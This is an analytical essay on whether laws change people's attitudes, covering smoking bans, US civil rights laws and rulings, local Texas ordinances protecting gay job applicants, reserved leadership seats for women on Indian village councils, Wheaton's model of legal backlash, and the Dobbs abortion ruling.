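Local restaurant smoking bans in Massachusetts had a narrower effect. Albers, Siegel and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of smoking regulations in local restaurants on smokers' anti-smoking attitudes*, classified the state's 351 towns by whether they completely banned smoking in restaurants. They interviewed 1,712 adult smokers in 2001–02 and again two years later, and asked how socially acceptable smoking was in restaurants and bars. A ban made smokers more likely to call smoking in bars unacceptable only if they had already called it unacceptable in the first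 interview, and the researchers described even this effect as marginal.

This resembles the result in Iowa, where the marriage ruling mostly changed the views of people in sympathetic groups. A smoker who already felt uneasy about smoking in a bar may have taken the town's rule as confirmation. The answers are hard to classify, though, because "socially unacceptable" can mean that other people object or that the respondent does. The rules also affected behaviour without changing anyone's mind about smoking in bars. Among smokers who had tried to quit before, those in towns with a ban had about three times the odds of trying again, though the bans did not increase the number who succeeded.

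Some smokers felt more aggrieved as restrictions spread. The share of American smokers who told Gallup they felt "unjustly discriminated against" rose from 32% in 2001 to 47% in 2007. Each poll included few smokers (176 in 2007), and the figure had been 39% in 1994, so the trend is uncertain. People who still smoked in 2007 may also have been more committed to smoking than those who had quit.

### Opinion as a cause of the bans

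Pacheco's other work is a reason to be careful with her 2013 result. *The Social Contagion Model* (Pacheco, 2012) examines why smoking laws spread from one American state to the next. The usual explanations are that officials copy policies that work or compete with neighbouring states for business. Pacheco proposed that the public plays a larger part. When one state bans smoking, residents of nearby states hear about it and become more supportive of a ban. Their own politicians then pass one or risk losing office. She found support for this account in both individual and state data. In the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012), she called public opinion "the driving force" behind the spread of such policies.

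Some of the antipathy observed after a ban may therefore have helped bring about the ban. The possible causes are also hard to separate at the national level. Pacheco (2011), in *Public Opinion on Smoking and Anti-Smoking Policies*, noted that opinion changed as fewer people smoked, governments passed more restrictions and health agencies published more warnings.

The two findings don't contradict each other. Opinion can produce a ban, and the ban can then strengthen that opinion. The 2012 study is itself evidence that laws influence people, because it found that a ban affected the views of people it didn't apply to. This could be an expressive effect, but it could also be an effect of experience. Support was higher the closer people lived to a state with a ban, and people near a border can easily cross it to eat in a smoke-free restaurant.

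### Liking clean air without learning a lesson

Hyland, Higbee and Borland (2009), in *Attitudes and beliefs about secondhand smoke and smoke-free policies in four countries*, concluded that support grows once people "understand the rationale" for smoke-free policies and "experience their benefits". These are separate explanations, because understanding the rationale means learning a reason for the law, whereas someone who enjoys the benefits may simply have found that a pub is nicer without smoke, a functional effect.

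The French results fit the second explanation. Between the first interview and the last, the share of smokers who had recently seen anyone smoking inside bars fell by 90 percentage points, and smokers' support for a ban there rose by 48. The corresponding figures were 70 and 35 for restaurants, and 33 and 27 for workplaces. This suggests that smokers changed their minds most about the places where indoor smoking fell most, though the comparison is rough because the researchers worded the workplace questions differently.

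Employees in Shanghai showed a similar pattern. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* reports that support for a total ban in all workplaces rose from 75.8% to 87.3% after a new law. Support rose most among hotel staff, whose workplaces had almost no restrictions before. Among hospital staff, whose workplaces already had rules, support did not change significantly, but it was high to begin with.

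Bar workers had more experience of the bans than anyone, and researchers asked them detailed questions in two countries. Pursell, Allwright and colleagues followed 220 in Ireland, most of them volunteers rather than a random sample, for *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* (2007). Hilton, Semple and colleagues followed 266 in Scotland, which introduced its ban in 2006, for *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* (2007).

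| Share of bar workers who | Ireland, before | Ireland, after | Scotland, before | Scotland, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| support the ban | 60% | 77% | 69% | 79% |
| think it is needed to protect workers' health | 82% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| think it is bad for business | 51% | 63% | 49% | under 20% |

In Scotland, most bar workers already believed the ban was needed to protect health, and that belief did not change. Their support rose after their fears for their bars turned out to be exaggerated, and relief of this kind has little to do with right and wrong.

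After a year of the ban, more Irish workers than before thought it was hurting trade, yet support for it had risen by 17 points, and by 27 points among smokers. The share who said smoke-free bars were more comfortable had also risen, from 78% to about 90%. But when Pursell and colleagues adjusted for workers' answers about comfort, the odds of supporting the ban were still about twice as high as before, so comfort may not fully explain the increase. More workers also came to believe that the ban was needed for their health. This is a change of view about the ban's justification, though they may have reached it because they noticed they were coughing less.

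Tobacco laws that don't make the air cleaner provide another test of the explanation. According to *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK*, approval of the British ban on flavoured cigarettes rose among both smokers and former smokers after it took effect. Smokers switching from menthol to ordinary tobacco would not have made pubs more pleasant for other people. Support for plain packaging and for making shops hide their cigarettes has also grown after governments introduced these rules. Experience could still have increased support in less obvious ways. For example, former smokers, whose approval of the flavour ban grew most, may have found it easier to avoid a relapse.

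### A ban that left the room full of smoke

*Aspirational Laws in Action* (Depoorter and Tontrup, 2023) reports an experiment that changed whether smoking was legal in one room of a bistro in Lower Saxony, Germany. State law banned smoking in bistros except in a separate room with a sign on the door. On randomly chosen days over three weekends, the researchers had staff either put up the room's sign, which made smoking there legal, or take it down, which made it illegal. Staff never stopped anyone from smoking in that room, and the ashtrays stayed on the tables either way. In the front room, staff always enforced the ban.

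Non-smokers in the back room stayed for 54 minutes on average and spent just under €7 on days when smoking was illegal. When it was legal, they stayed for 66 minutes and spent about €10, much like guests in the smoke-free front room. Smoke can't explain the shorter stays, because a particle counter showed that the air was somewhat cleaner on the days when smoking was illegal. These guests did not mind the smoke much unless, apparently, the smoker was breaking a rule that protected them.

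Participants' stated attitudes were similar whether smoking was legal or illegal. The researchers asked participants as they left how sensitive they were to smoke and how important it was that the ban protected their health. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average importance was 2.57 when smoking was illegal and 2.64 when it was legal, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The law affected how people reacted to smoking but did not persuade them that it mattered more. A guest who left early may have felt denied something she was entitled to, as she might if a stranger took her reserved seat, even if she didn't much want to sit there. The result fits the earlier experiments in which people judged an act more harshly when it was illegal, but here the reaction showed in what people did rather than in their opinions about smoking.

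The experiment could only detect changes in attitude that happened during a meal. All the guests lived under the same German smoking law, and the sign determined only whether it applied in one room. If that law had already changed their general view of smoking, the effect would have been the same on both kinds of day. The researchers also had only three days for each version, in a single bistro, so a chance difference between the days could have affected the results.

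### Before the law, on the day, or years later

People can't enjoy a law's effects before it starts, so comparing attitudes just before and after the start tests the role of experience as well as rationalisation. Kristin Laurin (2018) ran three studies around the time an expected change happened. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the first, in which she used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco around the start of a ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered just after the ban began viewed it more favourably than those who answered just before. They considered it less of an inconvenience and less of a threat to people's rights and freedoms.

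The respondents had hardly had time to discover any benefits of the policy, so rationalisation explains the difference better than experience or the attitudinal theory does. But different people answered before and after, and they gave their views on the policy, not on whether selling bottled water is wrong.

Laurin's second study is about smoking but did not measure support for a ban. She asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking took place in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to prohibit it. Some answered again shortly before the law began, and their estimates stayed the same. Those who answered again after it began recalled having smoked less in those places than they had first reported. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin interprets this as smokers adjusting their memories so that the law would seem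 less upsetting. They might also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

Her third study tested whether attitudes improve only because people find a new situation better than they expected. She surveyed 621 Americans before and just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, whether or not they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of him. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration became more favourable. This is good evidence that rationalisation can occur without a pleasant surprise. It doesn't rule out pleasant surprises after smoking bans, which change what people breathe every day.

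Smokers may also dread a ban more than they dislike living under it. *Smoking, Income and Subjective Well-Being* (2013), a study of local bans in the United States over about 20 years, found that smokers who did not quit became more satisfied with their lives after a ban, although their satisfaction had dipped just before it. Rationalisation, clean air and relief could each explain this pattern.

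An older study covered a longer gap between a law's passage and its start. Congress passed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, and it began in July 1966. The sociologist John Colombotos (1969) surveyed doctors in New York State before the law passed, after it passed but before it began, and once it was running. Their support had already risen sharply by the second stage, before any of them had treated a patient under the programme, so experience cannot have caused that part of the change. A response to the starting date, of the kind Laurin found, cannot have caused it either, unless passage alone made Medicare feel inescapable. Doctors may have concluded that the public was against them, or the final terms of the law may have reassured them. Either way, they changed their minds about an insurance programme, but not necessarily about what society owes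 to old people.

The tobacco surveys are too far apart for this comparison. Researchers did not survey the Irish smokers again until the ban had been in force for at least eight months, so support could have jumped when parliament voted or when the ban began, or risen gradually over the summer. The French survey at least shows that support kept growing. Smokers' support for smoke-free workplaces rose by another 14 points between 2008 and 2012, years after the ban was no longer news. An initial burst of rationalisation cannot explain that later increase, but growing familiarity with smoke-free offices could.

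## Did anti-discrimination laws reduce prejudice?

Reformers in the 1940s and 1950s hoped that laws against discrimination would also reduce prejudice, as white Americans got used to integrated workplaces. The biggest test of this hope was the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It banned employers and public places such as restaurants and hotels from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin, and banned employers from discriminating by sex. White opinion changed greatly in the decades around the Act, but much of the change came before it.

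### White opinion before and after the Civil Rights Act

In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center, an academic survey organisation, asked white Americans whether black and white children should go to the same schools, and it repeated the question for more than 40 years. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley's *Attitudes Toward Desegregation* (Scientific American, 1964) describes the early results, which show a steady rise in support for integration among whites in both North and South. Howard Schuman and colleagues later collected this and similar series in a book, which Krysan and Moberg (2016) updated. The figures below come from Smith and Sheatsley, in *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*. Where a year has two figures, they come from different surveys that gave slightly different results.

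| Year | White Americans in favour of shared schools |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 30% |
| 1956 | 48–49% |
| 1963 | 62–63% |
| 1964 | 60–62% |
| 1965 | 67–68% |
| 1970 | 74% |
| 1972 | 83–85% |
| 1984 | 90% |

After the Act, support stayed close to its earlier trend. It had grown by about 1.9 points a year between 1956 and 1963, and at that rate it would have reached 66% in 1965 and 76% in 1970 without any Act. The actual figures were 67–68% and 74%. Support rose by about six points between 1964 and 1965, but part of that rise made up for a slight dip between 1963 and 1964.

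This doesn't prove the Act had no effect. Support might have levelled off without it, and no state was exempt, so researchers can't compare places with and without the law. Civil rights marches, the Voting Rights Act, urban riots and the Vietnam War could also have moved opinion in either direction during the same years.

The North is the closest thing to a comparison group, because many Northern states already had their own laws against discrimination. The 1964 Act therefore changed the law most in the South. If it persuaded people mainly where it was new, Southern opinion should have begun to catch up with Northern opinion soon after 1964. But Smith and Sheatsley found that the gap between the regions on school integration remained virtually unchanged until 1970–72. This comparison can't detect an effect that was equally large in both regions, which is possible because people everywhere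 heard about the Act.

Southern opinion did eventually change quickly. On a scale from 0 to 5 that combined answers to five questions about race, white Southerners' average rose from 1.11 in 1963 to 1.47 in 1970 and 2.17 in 1972, about twice as much in the last two years as in the previous seven. Most Southern school districts had put off serious desegregation until the end of the 1960s, when federal officials threatened to withhold money and the courts stopped tolerating delay. The timing suggests that enforcement may have changed more minds than the passage of the Act, which would be a functional effect. But in the rural South, where schools were desegregating too, white people's average rose only from 1.31 in 1970 to 1.48 in 1972. The overall rise came mostly from younger and better-educated people in cities and towns.

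The Supreme Court had earlier declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). That ruling is a better test of law's expressive function, because for years it had little practical effect in much of the South. *Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes* (Schwartz, 1967) found little response to it in polls. In 1950, 41% of respondents wanted shared schools everywhere, and in 1956, white support for shared schools was 49%. The pace of change was therefore about the same as in the 1940s, although the two questions were worded differently.

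Approval of the *Brown* ruling itself rose from 54% in 1954 to 63% in May 1957, then fell seven points that summer as Arkansas's governor prepared to keep nine black children out of a Little Rock high school. In the South, approval was lower in September 1957 than in 1954, especially among people who had been to college. Yet the share of these educated Southerners who accepted that integration should come eventually was 48 points higher than the share who approved of the ruling. Schwartz suggests that people may have considered the decision unfortunate but thought it absurd to resist the law of the land. Similarly, some Iowans later accepted their court's marriage ruling while disagreeing with it.

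### Principles, beliefs and personal choices

A white parent could support shared schools while still looking down on black people. Another question in the series measured prejudice more directly. In 1942, 42% of white Americans believed that black people were as intelligent as white people and could learn just as well with the same education. By 1956 this had risen to 78%, and it was about the same in 1963. Nearly all of the change therefore came before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964.

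Public opinion on jobs also changed well before the law did. In the mid-1940s, fewer than half of white Americans thought employers should give black and white people an equal chance at every job. By 1963, a year before the Civil Rights Act banned racial discrimination by employers, more than 80% did. The Act could hardly have converted many more people to that principle. According to UConn Today's *The Civil Rights Act of 1964 Revisited*, over half of Americans supported the Act itself, as one would expect if changing attitudes helped to produce it.

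White Americans were less supportive of integration when pollsters asked about their own children. In 1954, 41% of white parents had no objection to sending a child to a school where most of the pupils were black. By 1963 this had fallen to 25%, though the pollsters had changed the wording and the sample somewhat. In the early 1980s, 89% of white Americans opposed separate schools. In 1983, only 6% objected to sending a child to a school with a few black pupils, but 62% objected if most of the pupils were black.

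People could also support integration while resenting how fast it was happening. PBS reports that the share of Americans who thought the government was pushing integration too fast rose from 34% to 45% between March and May 1965. White support for shared schools reached a new high that same year. Researchers might therefore conclude that civil rights laws had produced a backlash or that they had persuaded people, depending on which question they looked at.

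### Interracial marriage and *Loving v. Virginia*

Interracial marriage is a simpler case because the law changed on a single day. On 12 June 1967, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loving v. Virginia* struck down the bans on interracial marriage that 16 states still had. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) gives the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people before and after the ruling.

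| Year | Approve | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | |
| 1968 | 20% | 1.6 points |
| 1997 | 64% | 1.5 points |
| 2021 | 94% | 1.3 points |

The Hill's *Americans approval of interracial marriage hits all time high of 94 percent* states that approval increased to 20% after the Court legalised interracial marriage. This 16-point increase may not have been a response to the ruling, because the polls on either side of *Loving* were ten years apart, and nine of those years came before it. If approval had risen evenly, it would have reached about 18% by the day of the decision.

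Approval of interracial marriage shows no change in trend at *Loving*. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) describes the rise as generally linear, and the sharpest increases came decades after the ruling. Baptist News Global identifies only two sharp increases, one of them a rise of 16 points between 1993 and 1997. But there is only one poll from before the ruling, so we can't tell how fast approval was growing in the early 1960s, and a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

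Most of the states whose bans the Court struck down were in the South. In 1991, 24 years after the ruling, 33% of Southerners approved of interracial marriage, compared with 50% to 60% of people in other regions. By 2021, approval was 93% in the South and 93% to 97% elsewhere. If living under the new law changed Southerners' minds, the change took a generation.

Some of the national rise came from younger people replacing older ones, but many individuals must also have changed their minds. Among Americans aged 50 or over, 91% approved in 2021. These people were at least 20 in 1991, when approval was only 64% even among people under 30, the most tolerant age group. So at least a quarter of them probably came to approve after 1991. *Loving* may have contributed by allowing more couples to marry, which would be a functional effect. The number of black-white married couples rose from 167,000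 in 1980 to 558,000 in 2010, but they were still less than 1% of all married couples.

Many white Americans in the 1960s disapproved of interracial marriage but opposed laws against it. In 1963, according to HumanProgress, a website about long-term trends, 38% of whites opposed such laws. In 1968, Gallup found that only 17% of white adults approved of the marriages. At least a fifth of white Americans therefore seem to have held both views. *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 ruling that struck down the bans, was thus much closer to white opinion on the laws than to white opinion on the marriages.

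### Job applicants in Texas

Local laws are easier to evaluate because neighbouring cities may not have them. Fort Worth and Dallas banned private employers from discriminating against gay people in 2000 and 2002, while nearby Arlington, Plano and Irving had no such ban. For *The Force of Law* (2013), Barron and Hebl sent 12 students to ask about jobs in shops across the area. Each student wore a cap that read either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud". An experimenter put the cap on them, and they avoided mirrors so that they wouldn't know which one they had on. The students and two people who listened to recordings rated 252 managers on scales from 0 to 6.

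| Average rating of managers | No ordinance, "Gay" cap | No ordinance, "Texan" cap | Ordinance, "Gay" cap | Ordinance, "Texan" cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Helpfulness | 4.04 | 4.16 | 4.37 | 4.05 |

In cities without an ordinance, managers were 0.30 points ruder to applicants in the "Gay" cap than to other applicants. In cities with one, they were 0.06 points less rude to them, a difference of 0.36 points. The result held when Barron and Hebl controlled for company policies, local conservatism and the number of gay residents. But they had no measurements from before the ordinances. More tolerant cities may have been more likely to pass these laws, and the controls may not fully capture that tolerance.

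Barron and Hebl chose to measure rudeness because a court can hardly punish a manager for failing to smile. They argue that fear of a penalty is an unlikely explanation, and that the law more probably signalled the community's disapproval of discrimination. A manager might still be careful, since being polite is easy and a rejected applicant could complain. In the cities with ordinances, managers were more helpful to applicants in the "Gay" cap than to the others. This looks more like caution than a loss of prejudice, because an unprejudiced manager would presumably treat both groups alike.

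A laboratory experiment dealt with reverse causation by randomly assigning what people were told about the law. In Houston, 229 people practised interviewing a job applicant, played by a member of the research team wearing a "Gay and Proud" badge. During their training, some participants read that discrimination against gay people was illegal in the city, and others that it was legal. Those who believed it was illegal hesitated less and used fewer anxiety-related words. They also seemed to hold longer interviews, though the evidence for this was weaker.

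It is unclear which group the training influenced. Before it began, 92.5% of participants already believed that such discrimination was illegal in Houston, although private employers there could legally discriminate. People who read that it was illegal therefore learned little, while most of the others learned that the law allowed more than they had thought. The experiment may show that people treat a group worse once they learn the law doesn't protect it, rather than that a new law makes them treat it better.

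The measures were also indirect, since interviewers mostly used the anxious words to describe stressful parts of the job. And because every applicant appeared to be gay, the researchers couldn't tell whether the legal training had changed how interviewers treated gay applicants in particular or how they conducted interviews in general.

Both studies measured conduct. The researchers also telephoned 111 people in the Dallas area, and those who worked in cities with an ordinance were less likely to think their community accepted discrimination. The survey did not ask for their own opinion of gay people. Rice Business' *Does Legislating Fairness Work?* nevertheless summarises the research as evidence that such laws "boost acceptance" of gay, lesbian and bisexual applicants, although the results would be the same if managers disliked gay people as much as ever but had learned to hide it.

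### The *Bostock* ruling

On 15 June 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the Civil Rights Act's ban on sex discrimination at work also covers discrimination against gay and transgender people. The ruling surprised many people because the Court had a conservative majority. It changed the law in 28 states, while the other 22 already had similar protections. This allowed Deal (2022) to compare the two groups of states in *Bound By Bostock*.

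He used a survey of about 6,000 Americans a week from July 2019 to January 2021, which asked how favourably people viewed LGBT people. This question measures a personal attitude, unlike the outcomes in the Texas studies. The ruling seems to have reduced some people's hostility. In the newly covered states, the share who were "very unfavorable" fell by about 1.4 percentage points relative to the other states, or roughly a tenth, while the share who were "very favorable" did not change.

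An expressive effect is plausible because most respondents were not employers and the ruling gave them no new duties. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the ruling. Residents of the 22 protected states also heard about *Bostock*, but newspapers there noted that their states already had such laws, while newspapers in the other states presented the protections as new. If the ruling also improved attitudes in the protected states, Deal's comparison underestimates its total effect.

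The estimate could also be too large. The newly covered states were generally more conservative, so a larger share of their residents were probably already hostile. Suppose that 15% of people there and 10% elsewhere held very unfavourable views, and that a national event in the summer of 2020 led one in ten of those people, in every state, to soften their views. The shares would fall by 1.5 and 1 percentage points, and the half-point difference would look like an effect of the ruling even if the ruling had changed nobody's mind.

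Men accounted for almost all the change. The share of men answering "very unfavorable" fell by 3.2 points, while the share of women did not fall. Deal (2023), in *Heterogeneity in Attitude Responses*, also found that men drove the result. The estimated fall was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, though this is less certain. Deal suggests that conservatives may have listened because Neil Gorsuch, a conservative justice, wrote the decision. That would fit the idea that people follow authorities they trust, but it doesn't explain the difference between men and women, unless women were less hostile to begin with.

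Thompson (2022) also studied the ruling, in *Attitudes Towards LGBT Individuals After Bostock v. Clayton County*. According to Deal, Thompson found that attitudes improved but did not compare states with and without existing protections. Deal's survey question covered gay and transgender people together, so it can't show whether attitudes toward transgender people changed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the study of Project Implicit's visitors, in which anti-gay bias rose after *Obergefell* in states that had not yet legalised same-sex marriage. *Bostock* was also a federal ruling that overrode local choices, yet hostility fell where its protections were new. People may object less to protecting a colleague's job than to redefining marriage. The samples also differed, since Project Implicit relied on volunteers and Deal used a survey weighted to represent the country. Brian Wheaton,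 whose model of backlash UCLA Anderson Review summarises, reaches less favourable conclusions about civil rights laws and state Equal Rights Amendments.

### Women in charge of Indian village councils

A law in India changed attitudes in a different way, by putting women in positions of power. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leadership positions for women. The reservations rotated, and officials chose the councils effectively at random, so whether a village had to have a woman leader did not depend on what residents thought of women leaders. *Powerful Women* (Beaman et al., 2009) used this random selection to study villagers' attitudes in West Bengal.

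In one experiment, villagers heard a recording of the same political speech, read by either a man or a woman, and judged how effective the speaker would be as a leader. Men rated the woman lower in villages where the leadership had never been reserved for women, but this bias disappeared in villages where it had. Men in those villages also associated women less strongly with domestic work and more strongly with leadership. Women's attitudes hardly changed, apparently because they had been less biased to begin with and took less part in local politics.

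This effect came from women running councils rather than from the law's message about women's standing. The same amendment applied to all the villages, so that message was the same everywhere, but the villages differed in whether a woman had actually run the council. Residents' ratings of their own leaders also suggest that they learned from experience. They considered the first woman to hold a reserved leadership less effective than male leaders, but did not judge the second more harshly than a man.

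Many villagers had only seen their leader at work and had not cooperated with her as an equal, so Allport's contact theory doesn't quite describe this process. They saw a woman govern and learned that she could, much like an employer who expects a racially mixed workforce to quarrel and finds that it doesn't.

Men in villages that had had a woman leader no longer underestimated women's ability, but villagers there still preferred male leaders as much as before. The change in belief still affected elections. After a village had been required to have a woman leader twice, more women stood for and won council seats that were not reserved.

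## When does a law produce backlash, or no change?

State laws in the United States declaring men and women equal seem to have made men less likely to believe in that equality, the economist Brian Wheaton reports in his working paper *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (2022). He argues that social laws usually push attitudes away from the views the laws endorse. In West Bengal, by contrast, a law that put women in charge of village councils reduced men's bias against women leaders.

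Backlash here means that attitudes end up worse than they would have been without the law, even if they improve over time. According to UCLA Anderson Review, American men's support for equality kept growing after these laws passed, but at a much lower level in the states that had them. Wheaton suggests that the laws set belief in gender equality back by about a decade.

### Parents who push against the law

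In Wheaton's model, people want to act on their own values and want their children to share them. Children learn partly from their parents and partly from the law. If the law moves away from a parent's values, the parent compensates by expressing those values more strongly.

In the simplest version, b is a father's own position on a political scale, with higher numbers more conservative. The position he expresses through what he says and does is x, and the position of the law is L. His child grows up with the position c:

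c = γx + (1 − γ)L

Here γ is the father's share of the influence on the child. He chooses x to make the following sum as small as possible:

(x − b)² + α(c − b)²

The first part is his discomfort at acting differently from what he believes. The rest is his unhappiness if his child ends up with different values, and α is how much this matters to him. His best choice is:

x = [(1 + αγ)b − αγ(1 − γ)L] / (1 + αγ²)

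Because L has a minus sign in front of it, he moves in the opposite direction from the law. Suppose he and the law both start at 50, with γ = ½ and α = 1. He expresses 50, and his child ends up at 50. The law then moves to 0. If he still expressed 50, his child would end up at 25, so he expresses 60 instead, and the child ends up at 30.

A liberal father at 0 also moves to the right. While the law was at 50, he expressed −10 to counteract it. Now that the law matches his own view, he has no need to counteract it and expresses 0. Both fathers have moved ten points, so Wheaton expects backlash among liberals as well as conservatives.

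Neither father has changed his mind, since b stays the same. The conservative father's child ends up closer to the law than the father was. A law could therefore produce a backlash in what people say and still move the next generation's beliefs toward the law. Wheaton shows that voters who care enough about the future would pass such laws for this reason.

A man's answer to an interviewer has no influence on his children, so the model explains survey results only if men also give interviewers the position they express at home.

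### The state Equal Rights Amendments

Congress approved an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution in 1972, but it fell three states short of the 38 it needed. In the 1970s and 1980s, 16 states added similar amendments to their own constitutions, all by popular vote. Wheaton studied these state amendments because they were largely symbolic. Even supporters were unsure what the legal consequences would be, but 88% of Americans had heard of the proposal.

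He used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from the view that women should share equally with men in running the economy and the government to the view that "a woman's place is the home". He counted the three answers closest to equality as support for it.

Wheaton estimates that after a state passed an amendment, support fell by 5.8 points relative to other states. It fell by 15 points among men and rose by 1.5 points among women, though the rise among women could easily be chance.

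| Comparison | Change in men's support for equality |
|---|---|
| States with an amendment and states without | −15.0 points |
| The same, allowing each state its own trend | −13.3 points |
| Counties on opposite sides of a state border | −17.5 points |
| States where voters passed an amendment and states where they rejected one | −17.7 points |
| States where voters rejected an amendment and states that never voted on one | −2.5 points (not significant) |

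The last two comparisons separate the effect of the law from that of the campaign. Men in states that rejected an amendment had heard the same sort of arguments for months, but their attitudes hardly changed. To check whether men had merely begun to use the scale differently, Wheaton looked at where they placed the Democratic and Republican parties on it. Those placements did not jump when an amendment passed, and neither did men's views on other political issues, such as school busing and foreign intervention. The effect was no larger among poor men, who might have had more reason to fear competition from women for jobs.

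Wheaton found no sign that men's attitudes in the amendment states were following a different trend before the amendments passed, and no sign that the effect faded for decades afterwards. But the survey could show an earlier trend directly in only three of the 16 states: Louisiana, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. It first included this question in 1972 and ran roughly every two years. The other 13 states had passed their amendments by 1974, so they had at most one survey before the law, and measuring a trend requires at least two.

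The individual answers also suggest that not all of the lost support went to traditional views. The share of men who chose the answer closest to full equality fell by 14 points, while the share who chose the one closest to "a woman's place is the home" rose by 8. The changes across all seven answers add up to a loss of about 3 points, so some men apparently stopped placing themselves on the scale.

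One of Wheaton's checks casts some doubt on the idea that men were reacting to the law's message. Some men did not live under an amendment but heard about one because their television news came mainly from another state. They did not become less supportive of equality, and may have become slightly more supportive. If the message alone caused the backlash, there should have been some backlash among them too. They may not have felt that another state's declaration represented them. Alternatively, men in the amendment states may have reacted to practical changes, for example in divorce or employment law, which would be a functional effect.

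### Values or status?

Wheaton found a stronger reaction among parents, as the model predicts. Support for equality fell by about 12 points among men with school-age children and 8 points among other men. Some of the backlash seems to have passed to sons. Men born in the decade after an amendment were less supportive than those born earlier, relative to men in other states. Among men born in the following decade, the difference remained only in counties where one party had dominated the 1968 election. The model predicts this persistence because parents in those counties would have reinforced one another.

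Liberal and conservative men reacted about equally, which also fits the model. But in a commentary called *Progressive laws trigger backlash*, the social scientist Alice Evans argues that high-status groups resent low-status groups who claim equal treatment, especially when those groups use the state to get it. Her explanation would predict the same result, because liberal men had as much status to lose as conservative men. It also easily explains why women showed no backlash, whereas Wheaton has to add that gender roles matter more to men's identity.

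The stronger reaction of fathers is better evidence for Wheaton's explanation, since childless men have just as much status to defend. His finding that state bans on same-sex marriage made people feel warmer towards gay people is also better evidence, because those bans did not raise the status of any subordinate group.

Wheaton also argues that laws provoke a backlash, while more gradual social change does not. He found no backlash when women took jobs or won elections, but some of the evidence is weak. The standard error of his estimate of how women's employment affected men's attitudes is almost twice the estimate. Where a woman narrowly won a seat in the House of Representatives, men's support for equality rose by 6 points, with a standard error of 8, so a fall of several points is also possible. The voting results are more informative. The Republican share of the vote fell where more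 women took jobs, but it rose by about 5 points after an Equal Rights Amendment.

India's experience with women leaders is consistent with this contrast, but it can't show whether the law itself caused a backlash, because any resentment of the law would also have existed in the comparison villages.

### Do most social laws have this effect?

Wheaton went on to study other American laws and concluded that nearly every major social law of the past half-century produced a backlash.

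| Legal change | Attitude | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion legalised nationwide, 1973 | Support for abortion | −9.4 points |
| Bans on interracial marriage struck down, 1967 | White approval of interracial marriage | −8.5 points |
| Death penalty restored, 1976 | Support for the death penalty | −5.2 points |
| Medical marijuana legalised | Support for legal marijuana | −4.4 points |
| Same-sex marriage banned by states | Warmth towards gay people, from 0 to 100 | +2.7 |
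| Same-sex marriage legalised | Warmth towards gay people, from 0 to 100 | −4.7 |

Each of these shifts in opinion went against the law, whether liberals or conservatives had wanted the law. The estimates for marijuana and the death penalty are less certain than the others. Changes to state income tax and the minimum wage produced no clear backlash, perhaps because few people see their position on a tax rate as part of their identity.

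The evidence for these laws is weaker than for the Equal Rights Amendments. For interracial marriage, Wheaton relied on Gallup polls from 1958 and 1968, and most of that period came before the *Loving* ruling. His estimate could also be negative even if approval rose everywhere. For example, if approval rose from 1% to 8% in the states that had a ban and from 5% to 20% elsewhere, a difference-in-differences comparison would give 7 − 15 = −8 points. The ruling might have caused that gap, but so might anything else that made Southern opinion change more slowly during those ten years.

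The civil rights laws of the 1960s did not have the same effect everywhere, even on Wheaton's own figures. He studied whether white people would vote for a qualified black presidential candidate from their own party, and let the effect of each law depend on the size of the local black population. For the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the estimated effect in percentage points is:

25.8 − 0.989 × (black percentage of the population)

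The formula implies that the Act improved white attitudes by about 16 points where 10% of the population was black, had no effect where 26% was, and worsened them by about 14 points where 40% was. Wheaton calls this a backlash because the effect was worse in places with a larger black share. But whether the Act worsened white attitudes overall depends on how many white people lived in each kind of place.

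### The reaction to the *Dobbs* ruling

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution doesn't protect a right to abortion. The decision overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had established that right in 1973, and allowed states to ban abortion. Most Americans wanted abortion to remain legal, so *Dobbs* is an example of a court taking away a right against the wishes of the majority.

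Clark, Paluck and colleagues ran three rounds of surveys for *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*. The first was in April 2022. The second began on 13 May, after the news site Politico had published a leaked draft of the decision, and the third began three days after the ruling. They interviewed some of the same people each time and added a new sample in the second and third rounds.

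After the ruling, people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 points in the panel and 2.0 points in the separate samples, so they saw other Americans as further from the Court's position than before. Their own moral opposition to abortion did not change. Their support for legal abortion rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples but did not change significantly in the panel, which better detects changes in individuals' views. The May survey was the first to ask these questions, so the results leave out any effect of the leak, from which most people first learned what the Court was likely to do.

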